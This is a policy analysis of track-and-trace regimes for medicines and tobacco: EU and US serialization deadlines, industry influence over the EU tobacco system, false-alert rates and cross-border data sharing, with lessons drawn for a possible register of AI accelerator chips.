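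The last report in a pack's tracking record covers its delivery to the first shop. Nobody scans the pack when a smoker buys it, and its code is never marked as used. A counterfeiter can therefore copy a genuine code onto thousands of packs and sell them outside the legal trade without triggering an alert, so an inspector has to find one of the fakes. Packs for the EU market also carry security features, some visible and some that show up only under ultraviolet light or in a laboratory, which help an inspector tell a fake from a genuine pack with the same code.

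Suppose an inspector in Germany finds untaxed cigarettes in a van. The code shows that a factory in Poland made them for a country outside the EU, so somebody has diverted them. The database lists the hour of production, the first buyer, the payments and the last warehouse that reported shipping them. If that warehouse declared an export, the inspector knows whom to question first.

When cigarettes are declared for export but diverted, the fraud is much harder to detect before an inspector finds them. EU law does not require a warehouse on another continent to report what it receives, so a missing arrival report does not distinguish a false export from a genuine one. To find the fraud, officials would have to compare the tracking data with customs records at the border. A chip register that relied on the exporting country's law would have the same weakness once chips had left the country,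 which is the stage that matters most to an export regulator.

### Who controls the system

The treaty's ban on delegating tracking duties to the tobacco industry was partly a response to the industry's existing system. Philip Morris International developed a pack code called Codentify and in 2010 licensed it for free to its three main competitors. *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018) uses leaked company documents to argue that the industry wanted governments to adopt Codentify under the treaty.

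They estimate that the companies' own cigarettes make up about two-thirds of the illicit market, which they see as giving the companies a motive. The estimate does not measure how many of those packs the companies helped to divert, since a distributor can cheat without the manufacturer's knowledge. But even a manufacturer that played no part in the diversion has reason to prefer records that do not embarrass it.

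Joossens cites an industry document describing a plan to license Codentify to "credible" outside firms, which would then promote it to governments. In 2016 the technology passed to a new company, Inexto. Joossens regards the transfer as an attempt to look independent enough to satisfy the treaty. He also says manufacturers run the tracking system themselves in several countries, including Senegal, Mali and Ecuador.

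The European dispute is about manufacturers' say in choosing some of the outside bodies that do the work, which is a less obvious kind of influence.

| Task | Who does it | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing pack codes | A code issuer in each member state | The member state |
| Storing one manufacturer's data | An outside data-storage company | The manufacturer, with Commission approval |
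| Storing the central copy | One of those data-storage companies | The Commission |
| Auditing the databases | An outside auditor | The manufacturer, with Commission approval |

The Commission says that it has put "full control of the system in the hands of the national authorities". Member states issue the codes. In answers reprinted in EUbusiness' *Tobacco track and trace system* (2017), the Commission calls this the most fundamental task, because whoever does it controls the supply of codes and can make sure that each is unique. The Commission also says that it vets the storage companies and that the industry has no access to the stored data.

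To pass the Commission's test, a company must not be under the tobacco industry's control, and its managers must not own tobacco shares or have worked for tobacco companies in the past five years. It must have earned less than 10% of its turnover from the tobacco sector over the previous two years, and no more than 20% in any later year. Because these limits are percentages, large companies can earn a lot from tobacco and still pass. A technology firm with sales of €10 billion, for example, could earn €900 million a year from cigarette makers, even though it would probably not want to upset such large customers.

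Critics object most that the test doesn't cover whether a company has worked on the industry's own tracking systems. Joossens cites University of Bath research that found that seven of the eight data-storage companies the EU had approved had earlier commercial links with the industry, some involving Codentify. Some code issuers have links too. Atos, which issues the Dutch codes, is on the Bath researchers' list of firms that promoted Codentify, and Germany's issuer ran a tracking pilot with major manufacturers in 2016.

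Software is another worry. In a Pakistani court case, Inexto said it had supplied or supported tracking software in more than 35 countries, including some in the EU. Joossens wants someone independent to check this claim. He doubts that the EU's auditors would do so, because it is outside their mandate and manufacturers appoint them.

None of these links shows that a cigarette company has changed or secretly read the EU's data. Tampering would be difficult, since a manufacturer would also have to alter the central copy, which receives each report immediately. The Commission's case is weaker on supervision. A manufacturer's proposed storage company is approved automatically if the Commission does not respond within three months. The auditors' names and reports are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the audits are any good.

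Joossens and Roman (2026), in *A wake-up call for the EU*, want to end the manufacturers' role in choosing storage companies and auditors. They also want the audits to be published and to cover how issuers generate codes. In October 2026, they expected the directive to be revised by the end of the year, which could bring these changes. The treaty's members share some of this concern. In their 2024 Panama Declaration, they warned governments to watch for industry efforts to weaken the treaty, according to a briefing by the tobacco-control alliance GATC, *MOP4 at a glance* (2025).

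### Making manufacturers pay for diverted cigarettes

The EU tried working with the manufacturers before it built its own system. In 2010 the Commission and every member state except Sweden signed legally binding agreements with British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco, which run until 2030. The companies promised to check their customers, improve their tracking and share information about suspicious shipments. They also agreed to pay the EU and its member states, including when authorities seize genuine products. *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements*, a study of the EU's deals with the four biggest tobacco multinationals, says the companies developed Codentify to meet their tracking obligations, but that it did not meet the treaty's requirement for government control.

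The seizure payments work differently from a tracking rule, by giving manufacturers a financial reason to drop careless distributors. A manufacturer has to pay when its own cigarettes are seized from smugglers, whether or not anyone can prove that it helped them. The treaty similarly says that countries should consider charging producers, distributors, importers or exporters in proportion to the tax lost on seized goods.

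Such payments depend on telling genuine cigarettes from counterfeits. Customs officials told the European Court of Auditors that they value manufacturers' help with this, which is provided under separate voluntary agreements. However, a company that pays only for genuine packs has a financial interest in packs being judged counterfeit. This would be less of a problem with AI accelerators, since smuggled ones are genuine. A regulator could in principle charge the manufacturer or exporter for each smuggled chip it found, but finding them would be difficult if they were inside a data centre in a country that does not cooperate.

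The auditors concluded that the usefulness of the 2010 agreements "has not been clearly demonstrated". Neither the Commission nor the companies had assessed the agreements' effects, and nobody had updated the agreements since they were signed. The EU's anti-fraud office had never accused either company of breaking its agreement. This could mean that both complied or that the office did not look very hard.

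The auditors found that genuine products had fallen over time relative to counterfeits among the cigarettes that authorities seized. The payments may have contributed, since they were meant to produce this change. But illegal factories in Europe were making more counterfeits over the same period, which would shift the balance even if just as many genuine cigarettes were leaking out. There is some evidence that the other multinationals' cigarettes continued to leak. The *Assessment* cites internal Japan Tobacco International records that whistleblowers gave to journalists as a sign that the company stayed involved in illicit trade after making its deal with the EU.

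In 2018 the Commission asked the member states whether to end the agreements early, but not all of them agreed, so it kept the agreements. The manufacturers now call the EU agreement outdated too, and say their money would do more good if it went directly to national enforcement agencies. The auditors have told the Commission to assess whether to renew the agreements when they expire.

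## The record of adoption: deadlines, exemptions and ratifications

All of these systems started slowly. The EU made scanning compulsory almost eight years after its medicines directive. In the United States, new medicine packs had codes five years after the 2013 law, but after thirteen years, thousands of small pharmacies still don't have to keep electronic records of individual packs. The tobacco treaty gave its first members until September 2023 to start tracking cigarettes, and some missed the deadline.

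### The American deadlines

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act gave manufacturers four years to start printing codes and the industry ten years to start exchanging pack-by-pack records electronically. FDA has since postponed almost every deadline by declining to enforce a rule or granting exemptions.

| Duty | Who must comply | Original deadline | Date after delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a code on each pack | Manufacturers | 27 November 2017 | 27 November 2018 |
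| Print a code on each pack | Repackagers | 27 November 2018 | No delay |
| Exchange pack-by-pack records | Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 November 2023 | 27 May 2025 |
| Exchange pack-by-pack records | Wholesalers | 27 November 2023 | 27 August 2025 |
| Exchange pack-by-pack records | Larger pharmacies | 27 November 2023 | 27 November 2025 |
| Exchange pack-by-pack records | Small pharmacies | 27 November 2023 | 27 November 2027 (still exempt) |

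FDA announced the first delay in June 2017, five months before manufacturers were due to start printing codes. According to FDA's *Product Identifier Requirements Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* (2018), the industry said that few vendors knew how to supply the software and packaging equipment, and that some of the contract plants that make drugs for other companies were not ready. FDA accepted that some manufacturers needed more time and said it wanted to minimise disruption to the medicine supply.

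FDA was also late in advising firms on how to treat medicines that were packed before the printing rule and still in warehouses. *FDA Issues Delayed DSCSA Grandfathering Guidance* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the agency published its draft advice two years after the Act's deadline, on the day the printing rule took effect. The final policy exempted packs made without a code before 27 November 2018 from some of the Act's requirements, so until that stock ran out, a pack with no code could be either suspicious or just old.

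The electronic records were harder, because a firm cannot exchange records until its suppliers and customers are ready too. In August 2023, three months before the deadline, FDA announced a one-year "stabilization period" in which it would not enforce the new rules. Three months into that year, the American Pharmacists Association (APhA 2024) published a survey of 81 pharmacists. Although 86% knew about the requirements, only 14% of the dispensers said their systems were fully in place. The sample is small, and the true share may have been lower, because pharmacists who ignore the subject are probably less likely to answer a survey about it.

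In October 2024, seven weeks before the one-year grace period ended, FDA granted the staggered exemptions that run into 2025. Many firms had connected their computers by then, but the records they received had missing or wrong data. They told FDA that they could not fix these errors without significantly delaying deliveries, including deliveries of medicines already in shortage. The new deadlines fall at three-month intervals down the supply chain, which makes sense because a wholesaler cannot pass on codes that the manufacturer never sent.

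Unlike the earlier delays, these exemptions applied only to firms that had set up data connections with their trading partners by 27 November 2024, or could document that they had tried. FDA expected any other large firm to comply from that day.

### The small pharmacies

In the summer of 2024, FDA gave small pharmacies a separate exemption until 27 November 2026. FDA's *DSCSA Exemptions from Certain Requirements Under Section 582 of the FD&C Act* (2024) explains that these pharmacies needed more time, money and staff to build the technology and set up arrangements with their suppliers. On 6 August 2026, FDA extended the exemption by another year.

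FDA counts a pharmacy as small if the company that owns it has no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. This is more generous than the statute, which sets the limit at 25 full-time employees. A company with 20 pharmacists and technicians and 30 shop assistants qualifies under FDA's definition. The limit applies to the whole company, so a small branch of a big chain does not qualify.

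The exemption also covers a small pharmacy's suppliers when they sell to it. These suppliers may send records that list the medicine but not the codes of the packs, and the pharmacy need not check the codes on a sample of suspect packs. An investigator who finds a fake in such a pharmacy may have no record of which delivery it came in, which is the first step in tracing it.

The exemption does not cover the duties to buy only from authorised firms and to handle only products that carry an identifier. *A Refill on Relief* (2026), a note on the extension by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a warning letter that FDA sent in April 2026 to a business called Pure Indulgence Aesthetics. The business could not show that it had bought only from authorised firms, and it had handled products with no identifier.

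The extension is meant to give FDA time to finish a study that Congress ordered in the Act. According to FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) Assessment of Small Dispensers*, an independent consulting company must find out whether small dispensers can readily get the hardware and software for pack-by-pack tracing, whether they are prohibitively expensive, and whether they fit the way small dispensers do business. FDA must take the findings into account and offer alternatives, including a waiver process, and different deadlines if the rules would cause undue economic hardship.

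The survey for this study closed on 22 September 2026, and FDA does not appear to have published any results. It asked pharmacies what full electronic tracing would cost them. It also asked how often paper records go wrong and how many hours each mistake takes to correct, according to *FDA's Small Dispenser Survey Explained*, a blog post by LSPedia, which sells tracing software. The answers could show whether staying on paper is cheaper.

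The survey answers may not represent all small pharmacies. NCPA's *Small Dispensers Assessment Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), a letter to FDA from the trade association for independent pharmacies, reports that FDA planned to send 18,430 invitations and expected 922 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 5%. NCPA gets 4% to 11% in its own surveys. The owners who answer may be those with the strongest complaints, or those with enough staff to spare the time.

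The schedule is also tight. The Act gives FDA 30 days to publish the final assessment for comment and 180 days to hold a public meeting on it. If FDA uses all 180 days, it needs the assessment by the end of May 2027 to hold the meeting before the exemption expires. Even then, pharmacies would have no time to act on FDA's decision, so FDA may well extend the exemption again.

### Europe's fixed date and its latecomers

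The EU passed its Falsified Medicines Directive in June 2011 but set no firm start date until it published the detailed rules in February 2016. Those rules gave most countries three years to comply.

| Country | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Most member states | 9 February 2019 | The rules applied on time |
| Greece | 9 February 2025 | The rules applied on time |
| Italy | 9 February 2025 | The rules applied on time, but without penalties until 8 February 2027 |
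| United Kingdom | 9 February 2019 | Left the system after Brexit, with Northern Ireland last, on 1 January 2025 |

Europe kept to its 2019 start date, whereas the comparable American date was repeatedly delayed. The design of the European system may be part of the reason. A European pharmacy has to connect to one national database, which manufacturers pay for, while an American pharmacy has to receive usable data from each of its suppliers and so can be late through no fault of its own. But keeping to the start date doesn't mean that every European pharmacy scanned properly from that day.

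Italy, Greece and Belgium could wait up to six years longer because they already had systems for authenticating medicine packs, according to ECA Academy's *Stakeholder Workshop from 26 February 2016*. By 2024 only Italy and Greece were still using the extra time, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)274* (2024). The obstacle to adoption was a working older system, which left these countries with less to gain from the new one.

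Outsourcing-Pharma's *Concerns raised about Italy and Greece as backdoors* (2017) reported fears that forgers would use the two countries to send fake medicines into the rest of the EU. The person it interviewed did not expect a significant problem, because a fake sent from Greece to Germany would still need a code that matched the database when a German pharmacist scanned it. The risk would remain mostly with patients in Greece and Italy.

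That reassurance does not apply to diversion, because a smuggler can route goods through a country that keeps no records. Late adopters would therefore matter more for a chip register.

Italy made little visible use of its extra years. The government asked for three more, until February 2028, but the Commission held it to the 2025 date, according to *Drug traceability, the clock is ticking*, an article in the Italian trade publication Making Pharma Industry. The Italian cabinet gave preliminary approval to a draft decree only on 30 August 2024, and *Italy*, a client note from the law firm Baker McKenzie, called the remaining work "a real race against time".

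The decree came into force on 8 February 2025, one day before the deadline. DLA Piper's *Life Sciences News in Italy* (2025) reports that the decree included a transitional period to address the industry's concerns. For two years, Italy will not penalise firms that leave off the new code or seal, according to OPTEL's *Italy's transition from the Bollino system to EU FMD compliance by 2025*, a blog post by a vendor of tracking systems. Italy met the EU's deadline in law but gave its companies most of the delay that the Commission had refused.

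Greece also left much of the work until late. Kyriakides Georgopoulos' *Urgent action required*, a law firm's notice, says that the body responsible for verifying Greek medicines dates only from November 2023, nearly five years into the six-year extension. The Greek rules took effect on 9 February 2025. Zeya's *New Ministerial Decision 6030/2025* explains that a pharmacy completes its reimbursement claim at the same time as it scans the pack to decommission it. Linking the two steps could encourage pharmacies to comply.

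The United Kingdom is the only country to have left the European system. The British government's guidance, *Disapplication of Falsified Medicines Directive Safety Features* (2024), tells companies that import medicines from the EU and relabel them to decommission each pack and completely remove or cover its EU barcode. Otherwise a pack could return to the EU with a code that still worked.

### Ratifying the tobacco treaty

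The WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties adopted the tobacco treaty on 12 November 2012. The treaty needed forty ratifications to come into force and took almost six years to get them. By August 2026 it had 73 parties (72 countries and the EU). Another 18 countries have signed but not ratified, including China, South Korea and South Africa. The United States has not signed.

The number of parties to the treaty is a poor guide to how many countries track cigarettes. Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Slovenia have never ratified it, but EU law requires them to track cigarettes. Some countries that have ratified it have no tracking system.

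People often give September 2023 as the treaty's deadline for cigarettes, but each party's five years run from the day the treaty took effect for it, as WHO FCTC reminded the members in February 2024. The list of parties to the treaty of the WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties gives these dates:

| Parties | Examples | Deadline for cigarettes | Deadline for other tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 41 | EU, India, Türkiye, United Kingdom | 25 September 2023 | 25 September 2028 |
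| The next 22 | Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan | September 2023 to August 2026 | September 2028 to August 2031 |
| The latest 10 | Ghana, Jordan, Albania | January 2027 to August 2031 | January 2032 to August 2036 |

Of the 73 deadlines for cigarettes, 63 have passed. Nobody knows how many of those parties complied. In an October 2025 post, *Do almost 200 billion unique identifiers on tobacco products facilitate investigations*, Joossens and Roman say that 57% of parties reported having a tracking system. That figure comes from the WHO FCTC Secretariat's 2023 reporting round, in which 35 of the 62 parties due to report said they had one. The Secretariat collected the data in May 2023, before any deadline had passed, and warned that the reports did not contain enough information to tell whether those systems had all the parts the treaty requires.

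The 2025 round used a new questionnaire, so its results can't show whether the share has grown since. Of the parties due to report, 67% replied, down from 85%. Among the parties that marked their cigarette packs, only 56% marked packs meant for export, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat. That is about 18 countries. This gap is serious because untaxed exports were the source of the smuggling that led governments to write the treaty.

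The written reports for 2025 show that some members are much further along than others. Serbia had introduced a complete tracking system, and several EU countries had extended theirs to all tobacco products. India, whose deadline passed in 2023, had only proposed the legal changes it needed to start a tracking system. Countries including Mauritius, Nigeria and Togo reported problems such as having no working system, too little money or inadequate equipment.

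Sixty parties met in Geneva in November 2025. They set up working groups on research and on investigating and prosecuting offences, asked the Secretariat to map existing data on tobacco seizures, and invited governments to work harder at collecting licence fees. Life Science World's *UN treaty talks conclude with calls for cooperation* (2025), a copy of the closing announcement, mentions no decision about missed tracking deadlines.

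The Meeting of the Parties to the Protocol did agree a budget for helping poorer countries. Its *Workplan and Budget for the financial period 2026–2027* (2025) sets aside $200,000 over two years to help at least 20 of them introduce tracking systems. That is at most $10,000 per country, which might pay for some expert advice but not for a national database. Only $50,000 of the total comes from the parties' compulsory contributions, and the rest depends on donations. GATC points out that 17 parties were behind on their contributions in April 2025.

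The plan also includes $150,000 for the focal point through which countries request one another's tracking data. In July 2025, nearly two years after the focal point launched, governments were still choosing officials to run their side of it, and WHO FCTC had no figures on its use.

### Why the dates slipped

Regulators and firms give different reasons in each regime, and only some of them would apply to other goods.

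Fear of shortages mattered in the American medicine system but apparently not in tobacco. A pharmacist who has to hold back a genuine medicine because of a data error may leave a patient untreated, and FDA mentions supply or patients' access to medicines in explaining each of its delays. A late delivery of cigarettes harms no one's health, so tobacco authorities could safely be stricter. Many have still been slower than FDA, which suggests that public safety explains less of the delay overall than a reader of FDA's letters might expect.

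Cost is a more general problem, but few figures have been published. NCPA, which wants higher payments for its members, told FDA that the cost of signing up with a software provider is still "a significant challenge", but gave no amount. It added that insurers' reimbursements have not risen to cover this cost. It also says that wholesalers may refuse a returned medicine because its barcode has worn off, and that a small pharmacy has no parent company to absorb the loss. These complaints are plausible, since the average independent pharmacy has about 12 workers. But FDA still has to find out whether the technology is prohibitively expensive, so this is not yet established.

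In the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Collection of information on tracking and tracing systems*, some governments describe recovering their investment in tobacco tracking by charging manufacturers and importers a fee for each code. Most of the parties that reported in 2023 did not make the industry pay, even though the treaty allows it, so for these governments a shortage of money is partly the result of their own policy.

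A government that charges a fee still needs staff to write a law, run a tender and supervise a contractor. Most parties buy their systems from outside suppliers, and GATC blames the slow progress partly on officials' limited technical knowledge. Governments also told the Secretariat about missing legislation, weak leadership and poor coordination between agencies. In some countries the health ministry runs the system and has to work closely with customs and the police. Ecuador, Gabon and Kenya were among those that cited interference by the tobacco industry. Governments were explaining their own failures, and officials may be more willing to blame the industry than their ministers.

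Firms at both ends of the American medicine supply chain were delayed because they depended on other firms. In 2017 drug companies were waiting for equipment vendors and contract manufacturers. By 2024 buyers were waiting for sellers to send complete data. A firm that depends on others in this way gains little by preparing early, because its new system has no data to read until its partners are ready.

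### Whether the delays rewarded waiting

FDA argues that enforcing the rules too early would have kept good medicines from patients. This is reasonable, especially for October 2024, when many firms had built their connections and then found that the data were wrong. However, the warnings came from companies that benefited from the delay, and FDA's letter does not estimate how many deliveries would have stopped. Because FDA put the rules off each time, we can't check whether the warnings were right.

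The delays also gave firms a reason to wait. FDA announced each one less than six months before the deadline, when companies that took the date seriously had already paid for their equipment and those that ignored it had saved the money. After 2017, any pharmacy owner could reasonably guess that the next deadline would move too. FDA seems to have recognized this danger, because it told small pharmacies in a 2024 letter that the exemption did not justify putting off the work.

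But the small-pharmacy exemption does little to support that, because a pharmacy doesn't have to apply for it or show any progress. The exemption also burdens firms that prepared on time. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) notes that manufacturers and distributors may have to keep accommodating customers outside the full electronic system. The exemption for larger firms was better designed, because firms that had done nothing to prepare didn't qualify.

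FDA shares the blame with the pharmacies, and the latest extension is largely a result of its own lateness. It did not ask for comments on the questions for its assessment until August 2023, three months before the rules were due to apply, and the survey went out three years after that. It would be hard to justify punishing a pharmacy with a dozen workers for not buying a system when FDA has not yet found out whether such a pharmacy can afford one.

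The evidence that extra time went to waste is stronger in Europe. Italy and Greece had six more years than their neighbours, and the important legal steps came in the last fifteen months. They may have done some preparation without publicising it, but Italy's request for three more years suggests that it was not enough. After the Commission refused the request, Italy brought its decree into force by the deadline.

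Under the tobacco treaty, a government can wait without an extension. When the first deadlines passed, the other members responded with a reminder. GATC, which campaigns for the treaty, now suggests that countries not yet able to run a tracking system start with better licensing or digital tax stamps, which are easier to introduce and can bring similar benefits. This is sensible for a customs service with few staff, but it also gives a reluctant government a respectable reason to put off tracking.

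## System data and audits: errors, false alerts and data sharing

In December 2025 the European medicines system raised about one alert for every 1,250 transactions, and very few of those alerts could have involved a fake medicine. The EU's tobacco system has produced well over 200 billion codes since 2019, but outsiders cannot tell whether investigators use them.

Investigators can lack good data for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Sometimes nobody recorded the event, as when a pharmacist hands over a medicine without scanning it, or a firm recorded it wrongly. In other cases the record is correct, but the investigator has no access to it or has access and doesn't check. Better scanners reduce recording errors, but they don't help if investigators never search the database.

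### European alert rates since the launch

The European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), the industry body that runs the central hub, monitors alerts across the national databases. In the first phase after the 2019 launch, about 3% of all scans led to a false alert, according to *Track & Trace: EMVO stakeholders call for inspections*, a trade news item. At that rate, a pharmacy that scanned 200 packs a day would have had about six false alerts.

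The law bars pharmacists from supplying a pack that fails the check. RAPS reports that EMVO's members feared this could leave up to 2,000 products in short supply. They wanted pharmacists to keep dispensing packs with false alerts until the rate of these alerts had fallen at least a hundredfold, but a pharmacist who sees an alert doesn't know whether it is false.

Governments allowed "stabilisation periods", during which a pharmacist who had carefully checked the packaging could supply a pack even if it had raised an alert. Six member states still allowed this in March 2024, five years after the system's launch, according to the European Commission's report *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024). In those countries, a well-made fake could set off an alert and still reach a patient.

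The alert rate has since fallen a long way:

| Date | Area | Alert rate | One alert in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the 2019 launch | Whole system | 3% | 33 |
| January 2023 | Whole system | 0.18% | 550 |
| March 2024 | Seven countries with high rates | 0.16% to 1.17% | 85 to 625 |
| 2025 | Finland | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| December 2025 | Whole system | 0.08% | 1,250 |

The December 2025 figure comes from *EMVO and EMVS Update*, a presentation by Queirós on behalf of EMVO. It is 56% lower than the January 2023 figure, which implies that the rate was then 0.18%. EMVO has an interest in showing progress, but its own figure is still above its target of less than 0.05%.

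Most of the causes are mundane. A manufacturer may forget to upload a batch's codes, or upload them incorrectly. Every pack in the batch will then fail verification, so one clerical error can produce thousands of alerts in hundreds of pharmacies. A pharmacy may have old software or a badly configured scanner. A scanner that changes capital letters to lowercase, for example, will send the database a code that doesn't exist. Staff may also scan the same pack twice, and the second scan will look exactly like an attempt to sell a copy. The European Commission lists uploading mistakes, scanner problems and double decommissioning as the three main causes in 2024.

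Finland does much better than the average. Fimvo (2026), which runs the Finnish database, reports about one alert per 10,000 checks in 2025 and attributes this to consistent working practices across the supply chain. At the other extreme, Liechtenstein has a rate of 1.17%, but the country is so small that a few faulty scanners could account for it.

### How likely an alert is to be real

A low alert rate is good for pharmacists, but it doesn't show how often alerts are correct, which also depends on how many fakes there are.

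Queirós puts the system's traffic at about 14 billion transactions a year. At the December 2025 alert rate, this gives:

14,000,000,000 × 0.0008 = 11.2 million alerts a year

That is about 31,000 a day. A European Commission report published in mid-2024 cites the European Medicines Agency's count of 11 confirmed cases of falsified medicines since 2019, or about two a year. If each case had set off a single alert, 2 in 11.2 million alerts would have been real, or 1 in 5.6 million.

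This is too pessimistic. A case may involve many packs, and each of them could set off an alert. The agency's count also covers only medicines with a single authorisation for the whole EU, and leaves out those that individual countries authorise. More generous assumptions improve the odds considerably:

| Assumption | Real alerts a year | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| Two cases a year, one alert each | 2 | 1 in 5.6 million |
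| Two cases a year, 1,000 alerts each | 2,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Twenty cases a year, 1,000 alerts each | 20,000 | 1 in 560 |

The true figure could be outside this range, because some transactions may be operations that cannot raise an alert, and investigators may have found some of the 11 cases without an alert. But if even 1% of alerts were real, fakes would be setting off 112,000 alerts a year, and no published evidence suggests a number close to that.

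The Finnish figures support the same conclusion. Fimvo counts around 450,000 checks on a typical weekday, which at its alert rate means about 45 alerts a day, or about 11,700 over a year of weekdays. Fimvo's *What stood out about 2025?* (2026) credits the supply chain with keeping falsified medicines out of Finnish distribution that year. If so, all of those alerts were false. But the claim comes from a review of the year's highlights and isn't supported by a count of investigations.

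Cutting the false alert rate helps only in proportion. When fakes are rare, the chance that an alert is real is roughly:

(share of scanned packs that are fake × chance that a fake sets off an alert) ÷ false alert rate

A tenfold fall in the false alert rate makes each alert about ten times as likely to be real. If the chance that an alert is real starts at one in a million, it rises to one in a hundred thousand, and a pharmacist would still be right to expect a data error every time.

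Pharmacists who have seen only false alerts will tend to dispense the next flagged pack anyway, and the stabilisation periods allowed them to. A case can be confirmed only if someone investigates the pack, so the count of 11 confirmed cases may partly reflect how little follow-up there was. Countries also use different procedures for confirming a suspected fake, and no central file collects their cases. The European Commission accepts that some fakes may have gone undetected.

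It is also hard to tell from the low count whether the system works. The Commission argues that the codes keep fakes out of pharmacies by making it harder and more expensive to get them in. But every national authority that answered its consultants' survey thought the supply chain in its area was safe before the rules began. The number of confirmed cases would be low whether the codes kept fakes out or there were few fakes to begin with. Older records don't settle the question, because the European Medicines Agency's count of 30 cases between 2011 and 2016 was of potential cases, a looser category than confirmed ones.

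Some alerts are more suspicious than others, and sorting them is the most promising way to improve the odds that an alert points to a fake pack. If a thousand packs from one batch fail in a hundred pharmacies on the same morning, the manufacturer probably made a mistake in its upload. If a pharmacy scans the same pack twice within a minute, somebody probably pressed the button twice. An alert is much more worrying if a pharmacy in Lisbon tries to sell a pack whose code a pharmacy in Warsaw used a month ago. Queirós lists work on alert categories and their root causes among EMVO's current projects.

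This sorting is necessary because there are so many transactions. Germany alone had 50 million a week in 2025, according to *securPharm* (2026), a fact sheet from ABDA, the German pharmacists' association. At the European average alert rate, that would mean about 40,000 alerts a week, or a little over two for each pharmacy. A chip register would involve far fewer checks. If inspectors checked a million accelerators once a year with the same error rate, they would get 800 false alerts, few enough to investigate every one.

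### Packs that nobody scans

An alert rate covers only the packs that somebody scans. In September 2023, pharmacists and other dispensers failed to decommission 26% of the medicines with the safety features, according to the European Commission. By December 2025 the share had fallen to about 10%, according to Queirós's figures. More scanning could easily have brought more alerts, so the fall in the alert rate over the same period is encouraging.

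Missing equipment explains little of the gap among ordinary pharmacies. The number with no connection to the system fell from 3,967 at the end of 2022 to six, out of more than 116,000, by March 2024. Some pharmacists told the Commission's consultants that they skip the scan because it sets off so many alerts, which delay them and annoy patients. False alerts therefore waste time on genuine packs and also lead some pharmacists to skip scans.

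More than one in ten healthcare institutions were not connected to the system in March 2024, and hospital pharmacies complain that scanning packs one at a time takes too long. An EU expert group proposed in 2018 that hospitals use one combined code to decommission many identical packs at once. This saves labour but relies on the list behind the combined code being correct.

Each missed scan also leaves a code active after the patient has taken the medicine home. A forger could copy codes from empty boxes in the rubbish. Roughly one in four of these codes would still have passed the check at another pharmacy in late 2023, and about one in ten by the end of 2025.

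Pharmacists can also report a suspicious pack without waiting for an alert, but they rarely do. The European Commission blames unclear wording in its own regulation about who should report what. These reports matter because a pharmacist who notices an odd typeface or a badly glued box may catch a fake with a valid code, which the database cannot detect.

### Missing and mismatched records in the United States

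The American system has no national alert rate because no central database collects mismatches between firms' records. FDA based its October 2024 exemptions on firms' own reports of bad data, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

Errors in the American system also tend to affect more goods at once. In Europe, a bad code stops one pack at the counter. An American buyer compares a whole delivery with an electronic file, so if the file for a pallet doesn't arrive, the buyer has no data for any of the packs on it. FDA allows ten business days to resolve a discrepancy. Holding one bottle for that long is a nuisance, but holding a pallet of a medicine already in short supply could leave patients without treatment.

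Other errors don't stop shipments because nobody notices them. If the packing line stored the wrong serial numbers for a sealed carton, each buyer will pass the mistake on until somebody opens the carton and scans the bottles, which may never happen. Firms will therefore report fewer mismatches than there are wrong records.

### Records that investigators cannot reach

All 19 national regulators that answered the European Commission's survey said they use Europe's serial-number system for medicines in investigations, and 11 also use it for supervision. Regulators have difficulty getting records from abroad.

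Regulators are entitled to a code's full audit trail, but the European Commission found that the part recorded in other countries is "in practice not immediately available". Suppose a pharmacist in Vienna gets an alert because someone in Germany has already used the pack's code. The Austrian regulator needs the name of the German pharmacy, but Germany's national body holds the record. According to GMP Publishing's *EU: Updated Q&A on Safety Features*, the Commission has since told the national bodies that regulators should get the whole trail on request, including the names and addresses of wholesalers and pharmacies in other countries.

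Such access is probably contentious partly because of confidentiality. The combined scans would show how much of each medicine every pharmacy sells. A manufacturer could use that information to direct its sales staff, and a competing pharmacy chain would also like to have it. The European Commission reports that the firms' representatives who govern the system are in conflict over the use of the data, but it does not give each side's reasons. The manufacturers it consulted want to turn the system into full tracking and tracing, and some regulators agree because they hope to use it to monitor shortages.

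These disputes delay changes to the system even when the law is clear. The boards that run the system struggle to make strategic decisions because their members disagree, and the contracts with the two software providers do not guarantee quick changes. Even after a government grants its investigators access to a record, they can wait years for the software they need to see it.

The same problem is harder under the tobacco treaty, because its members have no shared database and depend on the global focal point to pass on their requests. In October 2025, two years after the interim version launched, Joossens and Roman described the focal point as still not operational. It is unclear whether it has handled any requests since. Until it does, an officer who finds a foreign pack has to ask for help through older channels between customs and police forces.

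The EU has become less involved in the treaty, though it could be pushing for faster progress. Joossens and Roman wrote in October 2026 that the EU had taken no part in the treaty's working groups since 2025. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, set up a group with the member states to discuss implementing the treaty, but the group last met in January 2019.

### The auditors' forty seizures

The best independent evidence on how European officials share information about illicit tobacco is the European Court of Auditors' special report 23/2026, which covers 2023 to 2025. The auditors examined the work of the Commission, including OLAF, and visited customs authorities in Belgium, Spain, Poland and Romania. They also surveyed the authorities in the other 23 member states and received 22 replies.

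A check of ten seizures in each of the four countries found that officials had shared information with another member state in 14 of the 40 cases. The country totals were two, three, four and five.

Officials did not necessarily fail in the other 26 cases, since some of those seizures may have had no link to another member state. But the auditors chose these countries partly for their place on trafficking routes, and they found that sharing was inconsistent even where there were signs of a foreign connection. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for the whole EU, but it suggests that cooperation was patchy in all four countries, which have quite different customs services.

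Customs officers also told the auditors that information from abroad sometimes arrived late or incomplete. One reason is that they have several ways to send it. Europol, the EU's police agency, runs one network for criminal intelligence, and OLAF runs another for cooperation between administrations. A separate convention governs exchanges between customs services in criminal cases. Most of the customs authorities the auditors visited mainly use Europol's network. Some officers were unsure which law covered what they were sending, so information sometimes went through the wrong system.

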